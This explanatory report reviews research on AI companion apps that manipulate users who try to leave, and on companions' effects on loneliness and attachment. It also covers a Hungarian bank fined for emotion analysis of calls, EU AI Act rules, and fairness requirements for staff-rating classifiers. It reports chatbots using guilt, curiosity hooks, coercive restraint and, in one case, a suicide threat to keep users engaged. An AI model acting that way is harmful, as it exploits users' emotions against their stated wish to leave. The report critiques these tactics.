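| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Acts as if the user needs its permission to go | 13% |
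| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to 107 percent, so some replies must have combined tactics. The apps differed widely:

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4 percent leaves out Flourish, a wellness app. With Flourish included, the average is 31.2 percent.

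Some of these replies are mild enough that it seems harsh to call them manipulation. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?" But even if we exclude every "premature exit" reply like this one, about a quarter of the other five apps' replies still count as manipulative. A more serious limitation is that the researchers picked from the popular characters that appeared on the screen in PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, which offer millions. The rates for these apps may not hold for other characters.

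In the audit, GPT-4o had no feelings for the companions it was leaving, but for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". A man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The interviews show that real users receive the kind of reply found in the audit. They can't show how common these experiences are, because Chen and Hiniker looked for people in such relationships, partly by contacting those who had posted about them.

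### What kept people in the conversation

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant sent a goodbye and received one of six fixed replies, five of them modelled on replies from the audit. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed |
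| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 |
| Coercive restraint (Jessie "grabs" the user's arm) | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 0.93 | 42 |

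The hook about "one more thing" multiplied the number of messages by almost 16. The ratio is so large mainly because people wrote almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The hook added about three messages and 82 seconds. Participants had to write back to learn what the one more thing was, which almost guaranteed an extra message. Eighty seconds matters little to one user, but an app with millions of users could gain a lot of time.

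Participants then rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read the reply. The researchers used these ratings to estimate which feelings explained the extra activity. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after each of the five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because people wrote a quick complaint and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra activity. This analysis is weaker evidence than the message counts, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the feelings.

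The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least once more after a manipulative reply. In 75.4 percent of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who responded to the arm-grabbing by offering to come back after eight in the evening. An app's usage statistics would count these people as engaged. A company that profits from that extra time is exploiting their curiosity or good manners against their stated wish to leave.

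The hook worked even without an established relationship. In another experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the hook was equally effective after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. Guilt had no effect on people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes, but De Freitas and colleagues point out that a much longer relationship might strengthen other tactics, especially those that rely on guilt.

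### What the tactics cost the company

Manipulation could be bad for business if it drives users away. The researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary app and asked whether they would stop using the app and whether the company deserved to be sued. Participants again answered on scales that ran to 100.

| Reply | Would stop using the app | Company deserves to be sued |
| --- | --- | --- |
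| Neutral | 46 | 17 |
| Coercive restraint | 74 | 37 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 31 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 17 |

The tactic that kept people longest therefore had no measurable downside. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people don't notice it, but participants rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they apparently noticed the hook and did not mind it much. They might mind it more if they met it every evening, but the study tested only a single imaginary exchange. A company that acts only on complaints will probably remove the arm-grabbing and keep the hook.

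### Where the replies come from

No one outside these companies knows why the apps reply this way. People ask each other to stay a little longer, so human text contains many such scenes, and models trained on it may imitate them. Fiction contains more dramatic ones. Irvine and colleagues gave Chai's 2023 chatbot extra training on novels and other literature because ordinary conversations had made its replies bland.

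Character descriptions may also lead companions to discourage users from leaving. On many apps, users write a description of a character and the model plays it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants started a relationship with a user-made character on Character.AI. The character came from a book she hadn't read, in which he had a mental illness. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but later insulted her and told her to change her dress. When she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. The model may simply have been playing the character faithfully.

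Training for engagement could produce the same behaviour. One version of Chai's labels counts a reply as engaging whenever the user writes back. Users almost never answer a neutral goodbye but usually answer "one more thing", so a reward model trained on these labels would learn to score the second reply higher.

However, Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. It may have changed its training since 2023, and the 2023 results suggest why a company might choose a different label. A reward model that predicted whether users would keep talking lengthened conversations by 23.6 percent and raised the share of users who returned after 30 days by 12.1 percent. One that predicted whether users would accept a reply without asking for a new one lengthened conversations by only 3.6 percent but raised the share who returned by 24.7 percent. A company that wants users to return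 a month later may therefore have little reason to discourage them from ending a conversation.

The audit recorded only the apps' final replies, so it can't separate these explanations. Flourish had a clean record, although 200 replies can't rule out an occasional lapse. This may be because it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose as well as a commercial one, and sold no premium extras at the time. But it also has a single supportive companion instead of a cast of dramatic characters, which might explain the difference just as well. A cast of characters can't be the whole explanation, because Replika also centres on a single companion and manipulated users in 31 percent of its replies.

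A company could find out why its companion app discourages users from leaving by sending the same goodbyes to its model with and without a character description, and before and after engagement training. The cause would affect the fix, since rewriting a character's description won't help much if a reward model keeps selecting the clingiest of several replies.

The requirement can be the same whatever the cause. When a user clearly says they are leaving, the app must accept this and not give them a new reason to stay. The team would have to define what counts as a clear goodbye, since a user playing a knight may announce that he is leaving the castle without wanting to close the app. The team should count each retention tactic separately, because complaints alone are unlikely to reveal that the app is offering new reasons to stay. It could also exclude everything after a goodbye from the engagement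 score, so that training no longer rewards the model for delaying people.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

In earlier research, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to a companion app reduced loneliness, largely because users felt heard. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. A survey of current users leaves out most people who tried the app and stopped using it. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, accept some evidence of short-term relief but also list reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm.

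*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

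On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season or a holiday, could have caused the changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more.

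The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and they show that a more humanlike chatbot is not always worse for its users. With the same amount of use, people who had the expressive voice became less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent.

Participants used ChatGPT, a general assistant, for only about five minutes a day, and 71.5 percent had never used a companion app. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with MIT, adds an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. Emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group of users, some of whom considered ChatGPT a friend, so an average over all users could easily hide harm to this group.

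### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, steered a Llama model, as Anthropic did with Claude, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions, assigned at random, every weekday for four weeks.

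At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those who had talked to the colder ones, and were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Their emotional and social health was no better.

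Addiction researchers distinguish between wanting something and liking it, because a person can want something without liking it. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants in a month-long trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. The effect is small and the trial was short, but unlike Fang's results on heavy use, the effect doesn't depend on who chose to talk the most.

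The strongest effects came from moderately relationship-seeking versions, because people found the most extreme one off-putting. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings used in training overestimate how much people will like a friendly personality in the long run. A developer could instead compare versions after several weeks of use, although that would slow every release.

### When a company changes the companion

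A user who relies on a companion also depends on the company that runs it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study by De Freitas and his colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent in the ChatGPT forum.

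Users described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else. Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20 percent in the Replika forum and 15 percent in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These percentages are based on the wording of posts, not on diagnoses, and people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI is not harmful in itself and can make people more resilient, but he worries that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions.

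The GPT-5 case is awkward for developers because reducing sycophancy is usually an improvement. A requirement to make a chatbot less flattering may need a second requirement for how to introduce the change, such as giving users notice and a period when they can still use the old version. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found more signs of closure when users had ended the relationship themselves, which is another reason for an app to let people say goodbye.

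### Attachment, addiction and the evidence for them

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this attachment or addiction. Dolan reports that a 2026 review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions of attachment and addiction. In psychology, someone attached to another person wants to stay close, turns to them for comfort, draws on them for the confidence to explore, and suffers when they are apart. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite harm. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not establish either.

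De Freitas, by contrast, thinks that attachment research already offers the right framework for these relationships, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by users who describe themselves as addicted. But *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

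The evidence is limited on all sides. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) graded 22 empirical studies by the strength of their evidence, placing 16 in the lower group and 6 in the moderate group. Impram and Szabo's review did not cover every study either, and they had lost the records of their original search. They conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated addiction, which does not rule out that some users are addicted.

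Developers can act without waiting for a diagnosis. The "one more thing" hook worked on people after five minutes of chatting with Jessie, so the case for limiting such replies doesn't depend on users being attached. To detect longer-term harm, a developer could regularly ask its heaviest users whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and whether they see their friends less than they used to.

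## A bank that analysed emotion in customers' calls

Budapest Bank, in Hungary, used software to identify angry customers so that it could try to keep them. The software analysed recordings of customer service calls between May 2018 and September 2021. In February 2022 the country's data protection authority, NAIH, fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000. In 2025 the law firm CMS still listed this as Hungary's largest fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

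### What the bank did with the recordings

Every night the software analysed the new recordings. According to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), it picked out silences, keywords and people talking over each other, and measured the speed, volume and tone of speech. The European Data Protection Board's online summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the result as a list of customers sorted by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Senior employees used the list to decide whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days and also used them to assess its call-centre staff.

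Customers did not know about this analysis. NAIH's *Report of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) says that the bank's privacy notice contained only generalities and nothing of substance about voice analysis. The notice mentioned quality control and preventing complaints, but not the aims of keeping customers and making staff more efficient. The bank said that telling callers would have made the introduction to each call too long. Customers also had no way to object, and the bank knew this when it planned the system. NAIH learned of the analysis only through a separate case.

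### Why the bank lost

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data. The bank relied on "legitimate interest", which allows uses that an organisation needs for its own purposes unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The organisation has to weigh its purposes against those rights before it starts. NAIH found that the bank had established its own interest in the analysis but had not examined whether the intrusion was proportionate.

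The bank's own impact assessment had rated the analysis as high-risk, and its documents promised that customers would be informed and could object. These were good requirements, but the system the bank built met neither. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy failed because no release test measured sycophancy. In the bank's case, a tester could have found the problem just by calling and listening to the introduction.

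The software's poor accuracy also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reports that NAIH found the software ineffective at predicting customers' emotions. Even when the purpose is good, an intrusion that doesn't achieve it is hard to justify as proportionate. DLA Piper adds that NAIH would accept AI assessments of people's emotional state only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some kinds of patient treatment.

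NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, to give customers proper information and a way to object, and to limit what it collected about staff. But as CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* points out, NAIH did not rule that using AI to analyse recorded calls was unlawful in itself.

Lewis Silkin reports that NAIH regarded the ranking as automated decision-making even though an employee chose whom to call. The law firm found this questionable, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The fine did not depend on this point, since Article 22 is not on NAIH's list of breaches. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice moved some way towards NAIH's view, holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant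 effects, and a refused loan is much more serious than an unexpected phone call.

### Estimating what a listener would say

Like the face classifier, most emotion recognition systems learn to copy labels that people supply. Software first turns each recording, photograph or text into measurements, such as the pitch and loudness of a voice, the position of the mouth and eyebrows, or the choice of words. A model then learns which measurements go with which labels.

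*AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Ali and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that the labels usually record what an observer perceived. The person in the photograph is rarely asked what they felt. Many of the datasets show actors simulating emotions in a laboratory. Most systems look for expressions at their peak, so they can miss the milder irritation of an ordinary phone call.

Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, separates three questions that developers often treat as one: what the speaker feels, what a listener thinks the speaker feels, and what the speaker is trying to convey. A furious customer may sound polite, and one who wants a refund may sound angrier than she is.

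The difference limits what better training can achieve. Suppose that 60 percent of the callers whom listeners label "angry" really are angry, and so are 10 percent of the rest. If the model gives a probability q that a listener would say "angry", and these two rates hold for every kind of call, the probability that the caller is angry is

0.6q + 0.1(1 − q)

When the model gives the label a 90 percent probability, the probability that the caller is angry is 55 percent. Even if the model predicted the listeners' labels perfectly, this probability could never exceed 60 percent. More recordings with the same kind of labels would not raise that limit, and any bias the listeners share would remain, as it did in the face classifier.

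### Whether expressions reveal emotions

Many systems rest on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that a few basic emotions, such as anger and fear, have facial expressions that people recognise across cultures. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers published a long review of the evidence on facial expressions and concluded that they do not reliably show what a person feels. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30 percent of the time. They also scowl when concentrating or when they have heard a bad joke.

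EU lawmakers took this criticism seriously. The preamble to the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 44*, refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, because expressions vary between cultures and situations, and even within one person.

Defenders of the technology reply that a system can combine the face with the voice, the words and the situation instead of relying on a single scowl. Latif and colleagues consider contextual information essential. A system can also learn one person's habits. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina cites work on training a system on an individual's typical expressions instead of that person's exaggerated ones. A bank could compare a customer's voice with her voice in earlier calls, so that it wouldn't mistake someone who always speaks loudly for an angry customer.

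This reply is partly reasonable, because Barrett's objection is strongest against systems that read an emotion directly from a face, and it allows that more evidence could support a better guess. But a system that combines five signals may only be getting better at predicting observers' labels. To show that it detects feelings, its developer would have to compare its output with what people report feeling, and those reports are imperfect too. Mohammad says machines can never infer someone's true emotional state, though he thinks they can infer enough to be useful in some settings.

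The bank only needed to know which customers were dissatisfied, and it could have tested directly whether the emotion analysis identified them. With callers' consent, staff could have rung back 200 customers from the top of the list and 200 picked at random, without knowing which were which, and asked them all whether they had a complaint. If the two groups complained about equally often, the emotion analysis was no better than chance at finding dissatisfied customers. The bank should also have compared the list with the much simpler method of asking every caller at the end whether the problem was solved.

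### Errors that fall on one group

A system can be accurate on average and still work badly for some people. In this invented example, software analyses calls from 1,000 customers who speak at a typical volume and 1,000 who usually speak loudly, perhaps because they are hard of hearing. Each group includes 100 angry customers.

| Customers | Angry callers flagged | Other callers flagged | Flags that are correct |
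| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical volume | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |
| Habitually loud | 80 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 37% |

The software classifies 89 percent of callers correctly, and it finds angry customers equally well in both groups. But it wrongly flags loud speakers as angry three times as often as other callers. A requirement that set only a minimum accuracy, or a minimum share of angry callers found, would not catch this. The requirement would also have to limit the rate of false flags in each group.

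Commercial systems have shown this kind of difference. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial face-analysis services. One of them, Face++, rated Black players as angrier than white players even when she controlled for how much they were smiling. Both products are now old, so her study doesn't measure the error rates of current ones. Latif and colleagues report more generally that emotion recognition performs poorly in multicultural settings.

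The harm from such errors depends on how the system is used. A false flag at the bank might lead to an unnecessary phone call, while the same error in a job interview could keep someone from being hired.

### Personality and values from ordinary text

Software can also infer people's more lasting characteristics. Mohammad describes stance detection, which classifies a writer as for or against a policy, party or issue. Developers used to need labelled examples for each such task, but can now prompt a language model instead.

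In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's personalities from their Facebook posts, with no special training. They measured the "Big Five" traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness. The estimates correlated with users' own questionnaire answers at 0.29 on average. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the chance of correctly picking the more extraverted of two random people is

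1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For 0.29 this gives 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is useful to an advertiser with a million customers, but a poor reason to believe anything about one of them. Newer models may do better.

Models are much better at inferring facts. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2023 that the best model they tested could infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments with about 85 percent accuracy on its first guess. A model can infer these attributes from details people mention, such as their commute or rent, but few people write down how conscientious they are.

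### Whether tailored messages persuade better

A weak inference also limits tailoring. If the benefit of tailoring rises in proportion to how well a message matches the reader's personality, a sender whose estimate of a trait correlates with it at r has an expected gain r times that of a perfect match. With a correlation of 0.29, that is 29 percent of the possible benefit.

Two large experiments from 2025 seem to give different estimates of that benefit. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 percent of the time, leaving out ties. Without it, GPT-4 did not differ reliably from people.

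Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models in conversations about politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Extra training for persuasiveness and better prompts mattered much more, and the models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

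The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Salvi's headline figure compares GPT-4 with people and so doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. Hackenburg's team compared personalised with unpersonalised AI, on a much larger scale. Tailoring a political argument to a few facts about a person probably makes it slightly more persuasive. Neither experiment tested a system that detects a customer's mood and times an offer to match it, which is closer to what a company with emotion recognition could do.

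### What EU law now allows

The AI Act has added rules since NAIH's decision. Since February 2025, its Article 5, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 44* explains that these places were chosen because of the imbalance of power there. For example, an employee can hardly refuse a system that an employer insists on.

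The European Commission's guidelines on the ban use call centres as an example. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* reports that an employer may not use voice recognition to track its staff's anger, but Article 5 does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger, provided that it does not track the employees at the same time. A recorded call contains both voices, so a bank would have to exclude its employees' voices from the analysis. Wiggin, another law firm, describes a narrow exception for staff training, as long as the results do not reach human resources in a way that affects assessment or promotion. Budapest Bank used its call analysis to assess staff, which would almost certainly break the ban today.

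CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists other uses that fall outside the ban. Detecting a pilot's fatigue is allowed because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. Inferring emotions from written text is also allowed because text is not biometric data (data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a face or voice). An employer that may not analyse an agent's tone of voice could therefore have a language model look for resentment in the agent's emails without breaching the ban, though the GDPR would still apply.

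Outside work and education, Article 50 of the Act requires organisations to inform people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirm that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, people must receive a visible or audible notice no later than their first exposure, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Notice does not make an otherwise illegal use legal. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* notes that the draft guidelines also applied the duty to analysis done after the event, which would cover a bank that processes its recordings overnight.

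Emotion recognition systems that the Act does not ban count as high-risk, so they will also face requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that these requirements were also due to apply in August 2026, but a change to the law in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. A company must therefore tell its customers that it is analysing their emotions, but the Act does not yet require it to show that the analysis works. The Act's separate ban on manipulative AI covers how a company might use the results.

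### What a customer or worker can demand to see

The GDPR gives customers and employees the same right to ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and to get a copy. They can also find out why the organisation uses the data, who has received it and how long it will be kept. The copy should include any emotion score. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a score that rates a caller as angry is likewise an assessment of an identifiable person. Budapest Bank argued that its system stored no identifiable data, but NAIH rejected this because each call had a number that could be used to identify the customer.

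If an automated decision significantly affects someone, they can also demand meaningful information about its logic. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain clearly how it had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the software only moved a caller up a list, she might get her score but no such explanation.

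People can also object to the use of their data. An organisation that relies on legitimate interest must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, and it must always stop if the purpose is direct marketing. Lewis Silkin reports that NAIH treated the bank's efforts to keep dissatisfied customers as marketing, so an objection alone should have been enough to make the bank stop.

Customers can't use any of these rights if they don't know that the bank has analysed their calls, and Budapest Bank kept its results for only 45 days. NAIH also pointed out that a right to object is of little use once a one-off analysis is over. A bank should therefore tell callers about emotion analysis before the recording starts, and let them opt out of it and still continue the call. Even a customer who gets her full record can't tell whether the software wrongly flags people like her more often than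 others. Checking that requires other customers' data, so only the company, an auditor or a regulator can do it.

### When better detection makes things worse

Inaccurate detection wrongs people by attributing feelings to them that they don't have. Farina calls this "knowing too little" and thinks technical progress may solve it, but she worries that the solution creates the opposite problem, "knowing too much". Emotions help people deliberate, either because they make values more noticeable or, on a stronger view, because moral judgements are emotions that people justify afterwards. A system that can recognise and induce emotions can therefore interfere with how someone decides. Farina argues that such interference makes it hard to call the decision autonomous or to hold the person responsible for it.

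She does not require anyone to intend this. She follows the philosopher Michael Klenk in counting influence as manipulation if an injustice gives people mental states they would not otherwise have had, and carelessness can be enough. The heater shop's program could count as manipulation if it learned from its sales to target anxious customers.

Farina accepts that the same ability can help people, for example by warning someone whose anger is getting out of control. That weakens the dilemma, because an accurate system is dangerous only if someone can use its results against the person it analyses. Budapest Bank's list would have been fairly harmless if the staff who saw it could only resolve complaints, but much more dangerous if a sales team could see which customers were too upset to compare prices.

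A company can also exploit the customers whose emotions it reads correctly while misjudging the rest. In the example of people who speak loudly, only 37 percent of the flags were correct, but flagged callers were still more than three times as likely to be angry as callers picked at random. That could be enough to make a targeted offer profitable, in which case the company would see no reason in its sales figures to stop.

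A requirement for accuracy therefore needs to come with limits on how the results are used. The bank could let only the complaints team see the scores, delete them once the complaint is closed, and keep them out of pricing, sales and any data used to train a model. An auditor can check this from the access logs without having to decide whether the software can identify what customers feel.

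## Requirements for a classifier that rates call-centre staff

Budapest Bank used its call analysis to assess staff as well as to find angry customers. *i\* Meets AI* (Sutcliffe, 2023) describes a telecommunications company that similarly trained a classifier on call records to identify dissatisfied customers and underperforming operators. The records include how long each call lasted, whether the customer rang back, and the satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 that the customer gave at the end of the call.

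The company wanted to treat flagged operators fairly, partly to avoid legal challenges, but a tester cannot check "fairly". To make fairness testable, engineers can find out what operators and managers care about, state how the system should make operators feel, trace what the scores depend on, and set limits that the company monitors while the classifier is in use.

### Finding out what operators value

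Operators will probably struggle to answer if an analyst asks them to list their values, because people recognise a value when something threatens it but find it hard to name in advance. Sarah Thew and Alistair Sutcliffe developed value-based requirements engineering for this problem. Their method gives analysts a list of values, such as trust and security, a list of motivations, which are long-term personal goals such as achievement or the respect of colleagues, and a list of emotions. The emotions serve mainly as clues. If an operator becomes tense when the analyst mentions call length, for example, the company's plans may conflict with something she values.

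The analyst begins with a "hunch list" of issues that might matter. At the call centre, it might include operators' fear for their jobs, their pride in solving difficult problems and their distrust of how managers will interpret the figures. The analyst matches each hunch to the lists, which give interview topics and design consequences. Scenarios help because people find it easier to react to a situation than to discuss values in general. For example, the analyst might ask how an operator would handle a customer's complicated fault when her own average call length was already over the target. Some fear shows only indirectly, through missed meetings, non-committal answers or a lack of eye contact. The analyst revises the hunch list after each round of interviews.

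Four analysts tried the method on their own projects and kept diaries. One was planning a website for sharing information about research projects and suspected that scientists would not want to share. He added interview questions to test this and found that most were happy to share details of their work. He also found that the scientists and their funders disagreed about who owned biological samples, and he referred the disagreement to the project's steering committee. A manager's belief that older operators dislike the classifier because they are slow could also be wrong, and the analyst should test it with interview questions too.

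Thew and Sutcliffe also used the method on a system that monitors people's computer use for early signs of dementia. Eleven of 13 interviewees were anxious about the monitoring, and the requirements came to include a control that lets users stop the recording. But ten said they couldn't realistically imagine how they would react to an alert about their own health. Operators may find it just as hard to predict how they would feel about being flagged, so the company should ask them again once it starts flagging people.

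### Writing down how operators should feel

*Requirements Elicitation and Repeatable Processes*, by Marshall, Murdoch and Sterling, describes a workshop method called do/be/feel elicitation. Participants list who is involved, what the system should do, how it should be, and how people should feel when they use it. The desired feelings are called emotional goals and are drawn in diagrams as hearts attached to the relevant people and functions.

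If a company sets a goal for how its operators feel, it can measure this with an anonymous survey rather than software that detects emotions. EU law bans most workplace systems that infer employees' feelings from their faces or voices.

*Emotionalism within People-Oriented Software Design* (2018) also includes feelings that people do not want, and connects feelings to features by asking "how" and "why". Suppose operators should not feel rushed. Asking how to achieve this might lead the team to remove the running timer from their screens. Asking why the timer is missing leads back to the emotional goal, so that a later team doesn't restore it by accident. The call centre's goals might look like this:

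| Emotional goal | Feature or support | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators feel free to spend time on a hard problem | The classifier compares a call's length only with similar calls | Survey asks whether they have ended calls early to protect their average |
| Operators feel supported after a flag | A supervisor listens to calls with them before deciding anything | Survey a month after the flag |
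| Operators do not feel watched all day | Managers see weekly totals, not live figures | Survey and access logs |

Hassett, Bennaceur and Nuseibeh (2023), in *Feel It, Code It*, used emotional goals to study how a large manufacturer treated its employees. They interviewed six women and five men. One employee said that people can learn from failure but that the company did not manage this very well. From this they derived the emotional goal "acceptance to make mistakes", supported it with the goal of a safe learning environment, and linked it to the value of self-direction. A classifier that counts every bad call against an operator would work against acceptance of mistakes.

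The interviews also showed differences in the work the company gave people. Of two employees with the same engineering qualification, the man got a job fixing and designing things, while the woman got one assessing risks and authorising changes. If the company had rated them both on technical output, she would have looked worse because of the job it gave her. Eleven people at one company can't show how common this is, but a call centre should check for the same problem before it compares its staff.

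The same emotional goal can mean different things to different people. In *Identifying human values from goal models*, Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues (2023) studied requirements for technology to help older people live independently. Both the older people and their relatives were supposed to feel "informed", but about different things. Similarly, a manager may feel informed by a list of flagged operators, while an operator needs to know why she is on it. Five of the researchers matched the emotional goals in six models to psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard set of ten kinds of value, and found nine of the ten. This shows that analysts can infer values from emotional goals. However, the researchers settled their disagreements among themselves, so the people concerned might have chosen other values.

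Cao and Alwidian (2026), in *Towards VAD-Based Emotional Reasoning in the Goal-Oriented Requirements Language*, quantify emotional goals. People rate how pleasant a situation feels, how stirred up they are and how much control they have, each from 1 to 5. The method converts the average rating x to a percentage with the formula (x − 1)/4 and compares it with a target. If operators rate their sense of control at 2.2 on average, the result is 30 percent, half of a 60 percent target. An average over all staff could hide low ratings from the few whom the classifier flags, so the company should report their ratings separately.

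### Tracing what the scores depend on

To find biases in the scores, Sutcliffe used iStar, a modelling language for drawing what people, organisations and software depend on each other for. Managers depend on operators for short calls and satisfied customers, and operators depend on managers for fair treatment. Goals like fair treatment, which have no clear-cut test, are called softgoals. Sutcliffe extended the diagrams to data, so that they also showed how the attributes of operators, customers and calls were connected to the classifier's input and output. This exposed several influences on the scores that have little to do with how well an operator works:

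| Measure | What managers want to know | What else affects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call length | How efficient the operator is | Busy times of day and year, complicated new products, the operator's age |
| Satisfaction rating | How well the operator helped | Products that often go wrong, small businesses without their own technical staff |

Calls peak in mid-morning, in winter and when a complicated product is launched, so an operator's figures depend partly on her shifts. An operator who mainly serves small businesses may get low ratings because those customers have more trouble with their equipment. If older staff work different shifts, the classifier would still penalise them for those shifts even if age were deleted from the data.

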